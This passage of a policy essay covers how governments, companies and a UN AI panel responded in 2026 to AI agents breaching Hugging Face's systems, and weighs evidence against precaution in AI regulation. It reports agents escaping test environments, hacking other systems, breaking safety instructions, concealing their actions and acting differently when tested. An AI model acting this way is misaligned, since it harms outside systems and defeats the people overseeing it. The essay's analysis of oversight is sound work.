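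Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, was more confident about the report's effect. In UN News' *‘The science is here’*, he called the inequalities that the report documents "impossible to set aside". But governments have set aside climate findings that their own delegates approved line by line, which suggests that they could set these aside too.

### The brief on the OpenAI incident

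Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The preliminary report, published during those months, found that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions, and that cases of disobedience were accumulating.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on 21 September, between seven and twelve weeks after the incident ended. No IPCC assessment has followed an event so quickly. The panel could move fast because others had already gathered the evidence. The brief's web page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, lists its sources as disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research.

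The immediate lesson the panel drew in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Stopping this incident therefore did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

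The panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It did not estimate how likely a severe case is, and it refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence of safety. It noted that some experts find outcomes such as human extinction plausible while others dismiss them as highly unlikely. The brief shows more of the disagreement on this question than the preliminary report did with its phrase "broad consensus", but it does not give the number of panel members who hold each view.

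The most useful finding for governments may be that no single country or company sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure in one organisation can spread across borders. It described incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, all drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, as options and made no recommendations. Two days later Bengio attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security, which gave the panel access to the most senior diplomats.

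In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the brief blames the model for a failure of corporate oversight. They complain that the panel says its wording does not imply a humanlike mind, but then describes agents as recognising conflicts and willingly making sacrifices. They would rather governments held companies liable, which does not depend on a disputed theory of catastrophe.

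The criticism is partly unfair, because the panel named neglected security as the immediate lesson and discussed liability. It pointed out that courts would struggle to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one firm to pay. But the panel's emphasis matters, because a regulator who sees negligence can use existing law at once, while one who sees a flaw in how developers train AI may wait for research. Later reporting gave the critics some support. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised safety concerns, and that executives had dismissed them, months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems.

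### The White House Accord

The report on OpenAI's executives came out on the day President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

The accord has four layers, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies should monitor what their frontier models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and use. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should assess them too. A committee of independent board members should oversee everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

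The accord created no new legal requirements, although its text says that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

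The stated aim was thus to show that the industry could govern itself. Journalists inferred that the incidents had prompted the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The accord's text supports this reading, because the companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino notes that three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents of roughly that kind. Anthropic alone had reported four.

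The UN brief is a much less likely cause. Neither Mascellino nor Basu reports anyone at the White House mentioning it, and the United States had voted against the panel's list of members in February. The brief came out only eight days before the signing. Both documents recommend or describe outside scrutiny and several layers of protection, but banks and airlines have long used these measures, so neither the White House nor the companies needed the UN to suggest them.

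American policy had also begun to change before the UN AI Panel published anything. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that Trump ordered officials in January 2025 to end the previous administration's measures to regulate advanced AI, and that in July the White House described AI as a race that a hands-off approach would help the country win. By early June 2026 he had signed an order for voluntary reviews of frontier models. Fortune (2026) reports that he had called off a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version, and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

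Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies in the accord had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. These new deadlines make a broken promise easier to spot, but the accord carries no legal penalty for missing them, so it does not yet count as costly action by the government.

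The White House also took steps in September towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. Amodei (2026) welcomes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline would help with the problem the UN AI Panel identified, that no country sees enough incidents by itself. It is also cheap, and two rivals can both want one even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### The European Commission

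Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. The Commission has not yet published its reasons for investigating, so the link to the incidents is an inference, but a strong one given the questions it asked.

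Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This could cost a company more than any other response that year. A company with a turnover of €50 billion, for example, could be fined up to €1.5 billion. But governments agreed the Act that grants this power before either AI panel had published anything.

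Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, and that the Commission therefore has no authority over tests on unreleased models. No scientific panel can settle that question. But if the Commission proceeds, it will have to decide what a careful developer should have known about its agents. Investigators could then use the UN brief much as Dutch judges used the IPCC's range of emission cuts, to specify what an existing duty required.

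### The calls to slow down

On 12 September, nine days before the UN brief, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The incident at OpenAI had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar aims could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He rejected the view that the incident was one company's failure, because milder ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

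Amodei already wanted stronger rules in June, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that measures such as transparency laws and controls on chip exports were "not enough". By his own account, the events of the summer persuaded him that the pace itself had to change. He cited METR's investigation as evidence on the incident.

Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without losing their commercial advantage, so Anthropic also has an interest in its rivals slowing down at the same time. *AI leaders join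 call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the leaders of some other large AI companies backed the call within two days.

Amodei's second essay, in November, outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed training its next frontier model by about six weeks, until January. This is a real but small sacrifice, and a company made it voluntarily.

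OpenAI published its own statement on pacing on 30 November. Linford notes that it set out limits but gave governments no role in them. The statement's timing suggests that OpenAI was partly responding to its rival, but the incident had already put the company under pressure. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI, had also started by mid-October.

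Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to a parliamentary committee on the same day as OpenAI. He wanted countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, but he did not ask for a halt. He promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he based his warning on conversations over the previous days with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. He had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier.

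Burnham had the institute publish its briefing letter to him. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham also pointed to a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI, but an investigation was still under way.

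His announcement mentions neither AI panel. The omission of the International AI Safety Report is striking because Britain commissioned it and its secretariat sits in the AI Security Institute. Staff who worked on the report may well have informed the letter, so its findings could have reached the prime minister even though he did not name it. But the institute also tests models itself and can brief him within days, whereas the report was published in February.

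Some of Britain's measures do cost money or impose legal duties. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government also promised to pass a bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and face tougher fines. It had introduced that bill in November 2025, well before the events Burnham cited.

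### Which causes fit the order of events

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early June | Trump signs an order for voluntary reviews of frontier models |
| May to July | AI agents at OpenAI breach Hugging Face's systems |
| 1 July | UN AI Panel publishes its preliminary report |
| 6–7 July | First Global Dialogue meets in Geneva |
| August | METR publishes its investigation of the incident |
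| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress |
| 21 September | UN AI Panel publishes its brief |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord |
| By mid-October | European Commission questions Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 30 November | Anthropic, OpenAI and Burnham make their proposals |

The incidents are the most plausible common cause. Amodei names one directly, the accord's wording matches them, and the Commission's questions are about them. Burnham relied more on the speed of AI progress and on a cyberattack at home, but he too was responding to recent events. Several governments and companies that had known about the general risk for years acted within months of a specific failure. Hart and Victor's point about climate policy applies here, since advocates used an opening to promote existing ideas, such as outside audits.

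The companies' disclosures mattered almost as much as the incidents themselves, because an incident inside a company has no political effect until somebody reveals it. Every response relied on both, so their effects are hard to separate. Relying on the companies is also uncomfortable, because those that might face new rules supplied much of the evidence, and their leaders explained it to the prime minister in person. METR's investigation was a partial check on their account.

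National testing institutes rank next because of one well-documented case. Burnham said publicly that the AI Security Institute had briefed him, and he had the letter published. The UN AI Panel ranks last because nobody responsible for any of these decisions is known to have cited its work as a reason.

That ranking depends heavily on what people chose to say in public. American officials had a political reason not to credit a UN body they had opposed, and Burnham may have preferred to promote a British institute. A diplomat who read the brief in September could also have pressed privately for stronger action. But even if the panel had not existed, Amodei, the White House and Burnham would still have had all the reasons they gave.

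### How the record compares with the IPCC's first years

By early December 2026, the UN AI Panel had been working for nine months. The IPCC had published nothing at the same stage, in August 1989. It finished its first assessment in August 1990, and the General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate treaty that December, 25 months after the IPCC's first meeting. Talks on an AI treaty would have to open by April 2028 to match that pace.

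The International AI Safety Report offers a closer comparison because its first full edition is 22 months old. Governments signed the climate convention about 22 months after the IPCC's first assessment, but they have not opened negotiations on an AI treaty since the safety report came out. Part of the difference comes from how the bodies began. The governments that commissioned and approved the IPCC's assessment also negotiated the convention, and several already wanted a treaty. In 2026 the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, backed neither AI panel.

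However, governments agreed to binding emissions cuts only in the Kyoto Protocol, seven years after the IPCC's first assessment. When the IPCC was as old as the AI panels are now, governments had not yet taken any costly action in response to its work.

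## Should governments wait for scientific agreement about AI?

The AI panels may gain influence as they get older, but governments have to make decisions about AI in the meantime. If they act on the weak evidence they have, they may lock in measures that do not work or even do harm, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may act too late and leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

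The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the same dilemma but says less about the risks of acting early. It says that policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but that the evidence may arrive too late to use. The United Nations (2026) announced the panel's report in similar terms, and António Guterres added that "the cost of waiting is rising". This wording makes the choice look easier than it is because it leaves out the damage a bad rule can do.

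Evidence about AI arrives late partly because developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and partly because they keep much of what they learn to themselves. Bengio and colleagues add that some obstacles would remain even with good evidence. Competition rewards companies for releasing models quickly, and much of the harm may fall on people who are not their customers.

### How much evidence is enough

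In September 2024 California's governor was considering SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier AI that he vetoed later that month. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence about the risks, because a major law passed without a clear understanding of the danger might do more harm than good. The paper did not define "highly committal", but a ban that is costly and hard to reverse would presumably qualify.

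They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what existing technology makes possible. If a criminal can find the same instructions with a search engine, restricting an AI model prevents little harm.

Bommasani and colleagues called for more transparency, suggested a register of capable models and wanted an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports from real use. The group has since argued that governments should speed up the production of evidence, for instance by requiring large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. It also wants legal protection for outside researchers. Honest researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action because testing a model's safeguards involves trying to get around them, which many companies' terms of service forbid.

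In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is essential, but argue that a government that demands too much evidence before acting can stop anyone from gathering it.

They first argue that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes produced aggressive and threatening messages. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily train a model not to insult a group of people openly, but it is harder to detect subtler bias in the words the model associates with that group. And a good safety record is weak evidence that a new kind of accident won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before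 it broke apart in 1986.

Casper and colleagues use tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change as historical cases. In each, companies that would lose from regulation emphasised uncertainty and asked for more research. A cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, an opponent of climate action, called the science too uncertain "to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print these statements beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay. He later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

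These cases show that people with money at stake can misuse calls for evidence, but they don't show that such calls are usually wrong, because all four dangers turned out to be real. A fair test would include alarms that proved exaggerated, such as the fear that approved genetically modified crops were worse for health than conventional ones. Tobacco is also an imperfect comparison for AI. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so in 1965 Congress was dealing with people who denied strong evidence. Much of the evidence about the worst dangers of AI does not exist yet.

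AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen*, which also compares AI with tobacco, acknowledges another difference, that some leading figures in AI draw attention to its risks themselves. Industry's influence on research is still a reasonable concern. The article cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, where 88% of AI faculty had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Casper and colleagues complain that the 2024 statement did not mention the company ties of five of its 17 signatories. The group has since disclosed its members' affiliations. Such ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

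### Where the two sides agree

The fight over SB 1047 made the dispute look larger in 2024. Transformer observed that many people calling for evidence-based policy were critics of the bill who doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic. These critics implied that lawmakers should not act on such risks until scientists knew more.

The two groups of researchers hold fairly similar views on what governments should do. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it strengthens the case for process rules, because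 a government that knows little has more to gain from making companies disclose what they know.

Bommasani and colleagues reserve a high standard of evidence for highly committal policy, so they too would ask for more evidence before a ban than before a disclosure rule. They now also cite tobacco and fossil fuels as warnings. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper both served in the writing group for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which starts from the evidence dilemma.

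They differ more over how much evidence a process rule needs. Several governments apply rules only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues objected that no solid evidence supported the thresholds chosen, and asked for more rigorous studies. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor guide to danger, but reply that if a company above the threshold only has to register its model, a badly chosen threshold just means some paperwork. This argument is convincing for registration but less so for outside risk assessments, which take up skilled people's time and may expose trade secrets.

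### When waiting is the better choice

A small example helps separate the reasons for acting from the reasons for waiting. Its numbers are not estimates of any real risk from AI.

Suppose a government can act now at a cost c. There is a probability p that the danger is real, in which case it will do harm H. Early action prevents a share a of that harm, and late action prevents a smaller share b. If the government waits, it learns for certain whether the danger is real and pays c only if it is.

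If the government acts now, it pays c whatever happens and still suffers any harm that early action fails to prevent. Its expected loss is c + p(1 − a)H. If it waits, it loses something only when the danger is real, so its expected loss is p[c + (1 − b)H]. Acting now is therefore better when

c(1 − p) < p(a − b)H

The left side is the expected waste from acting against a danger that does not exist, and the right side is the extra harm the government should expect if it delays. With c = 1, p = 0.1, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.06H.

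| Harm if the danger is real | Expected loss from acting now | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Wait |
| H = 100 | 3.0 | 8.1 | Act now |

Acting becomes the better choice when the harm exceeds 15. If the harm is 100, the government should act even though there is a 90% chance that the danger does not exist.

Warning time affects b. If plenty of time remains, late action works almost as well as early action, so governments lose little by waiting. If b were 0.7 instead of 0.2, the harm would have to exceed 90 to justify acting early.

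The example favours waiting because it assumes that the government will learn the truth. The government may not learn it, because companies can keep results private and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. If the government learns nothing by waiting, it will later face the same 10% chance with a weaker remedy at the same price. Acting late is then always worse than acting now, so the choice is between acting now and never acting. Acting now is better when c is less than paH, which here means a harm above 12.5. With a harm of 14, a government should wait if it expects to learn the truth and act immediately if it does not. Learning the truth from the disaster itself would not help, since by then it may be too late to prevent any of the harm.

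Early action can also be hard to undo. A law may outlive its purpose because agencies and companies have organised themselves around it. Suppose an unnecessary rule costs a further 9 to live with or repeal. The left side of the inequality rises from 0.9 to 9, and early action is worthwhile only if the harm exceeds 150. If the harm is 100, early action was worthwhile before, but waiting is now better. A badly designed rule also weakens the case for early action, because it reduces a.

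The formula cannot settle arguments over expensive measures while experts' estimates of p differ more than a hundredfold. With a harm of 100, the original measure is worthwhile only if p is above about 1.6%. Suppose a reporting rule costs 0.01 and adopting it now rather than later would prevent an extra tenth of the same harm. Adopting it now is worthwhile if p is above about 0.1%. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the median sceptic ended at 0.12% and the median worried participant at 20%. If they used those figures for p, they would disagree about the expensive measure but could both support the reporting rule.

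### The precautionary principle

At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments adopted a version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They had acted similarly in 1987, when they signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Stronger versions of the principle forbid a technology until the people who want to introduce it can show that it is safe.

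The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because both regulation and inaction carry risks. According to the UN AI Panel, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and with follow-up treatment this has saved thousands from preventable blindness. A government that banned such tools until their makers had proved them safe would have caused serious and irreversible harm, the kind of harm the principle is meant to prevent. Rules for frontier models would not normally cover such a specialised tool, but a general ban might delay other tools that are equally useful.

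Nassim Taleb and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in 2014 by reserving the precautionary principle for dangers that could cause irreversible global ruin. They included genetically modified crops, largely because of possible damage to ecosystems, but many scientists disagreed. So people still argue about which dangers even the narrower principle covers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a precautionary approach to AI. Casper and colleagues quote them as saying that estimating the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence is "not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. On this view, policymakers should avoid commitments based on speculative numbers. But a government that refuses to estimate the danger still has to decide whether to wait, and waiting makes sense only if the danger is unlikely, fairly small or manageable later.

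Sunstein's objection does not apply to the Rio version, because that version covers only cost-effective measures. To identify these, a government has to compare the costs of possible measures with the harm they might prevent, which requires something like the calculation above.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that a government could adopt before it knows which dangers are real. Developers would have to register frontier models, assess their risks, let independent experts do the same, and report serious incidents. They would also have to document how they would shut a system down. Other measures would protect whistleblowers and let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors.

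Much of the list concerns documents because companies have a reason not to write dangers down. If an engineer emails a manager to warn of a flaw, an opposing lawyer may later use the email in court. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice to be careful with such messages for this reason. If the law requires a written risk assessment that courts and the public can examine, a company can no longer protect itself by leaving the danger out of its records. It also has a reason to take more care, because a poor assessment would look bad beside a competitor's.

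In a February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one, a government institute to study AI. None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments. California has since written some of the measures into law.

Disclosure and testing rules prevent little harm by themselves. They make it more likely that waiting will reveal the truth, and they make late action more effective because officials find out about problems sooner. But officials have to be able to understand the reports, and the UN AI Panel writes that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI.

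Companies may object that disclosure leads to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. They also propose giving regulators the full documents and the public a redacted version, which would protect trade secrets better than full publication.

### Commitments triggered by thresholds

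A government can also decide now what it will do if a particular danger appears. In an if-then commitment, people agree in advance on a result and the response it will trigger. For example, if tests show that a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must tighten its security and restrict access before releasing the model.

People who disagree about when AI will reach a given capability can still accept a rule that takes effect only when it does. Those who think the capability is decades away expect the rule to impose almost no burden until then, and those who expect it next year get a safeguard in time. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. Casper and colleagues found this and the group's other milestones easy to agree with but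 too vague to use.

AI companies have written more specific commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 safety policies companies had published by that December. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which the company would halt development. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers strengthened their safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

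The wording of a threshold affects how well it works. OpenAI's threshold depended on whether a model gave novices "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Two honest experts could test the same model and disagree about whether its help was meaningful. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, relied more on benchmark scores, which are clearer but go out of date.

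A threshold also has to leave time to respond. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. A developer that needs a year to prepare its safeguards would have to start when the horizon is about a tenth of the length it considers dangerous.

### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed?

The company that built the model usually decides what level of risk is acceptable. The EU's code of practice asks companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. California's law requires the largest developers to describe how they set and assess their thresholds. Both let the company choose the threshold. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before a model is released, whether its developer is right that the risks are acceptable.

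The developer knows the most about its model but also has the most to lose by declaring it dangerous. An outside reviewer can question the developer's decision, as METR did over Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but cannot force the developer to act.

Private auditors could see internal documents, as the White House Accord intends, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one. A public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute does not depend on developers' fees, but it may need their permission to test unreleased models. The European Commission can demand access and impose fines. Within one jurisdiction, a technical institute could run the tests and a regulator could declare the result.

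A treaty would need a different arrangement, because neither China nor the United States is likely to accept a verdict on its own models from the other's institute. The UN AI Panel might look more neutral to many governments, but it cannot demand data from companies, and the United States has rejected it. Both countries would find it easier to trust inspectors they had chosen jointly.

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesizing it and forming a consensus, and argues that AI policy has no established way to do the last. A government needs less consensus if it ties action to a threshold. Experts would have to agree on the test and on what result crosses the threshold, preferably before anyone runs the test, but not on the probability of a catastrophe.

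The rule should also specify what happens if the inspectors cannot tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. It could require the stronger safeguards until the developer provides enough evidence to settle the question. The developer, which holds the evidence, would then have a reason to share it.
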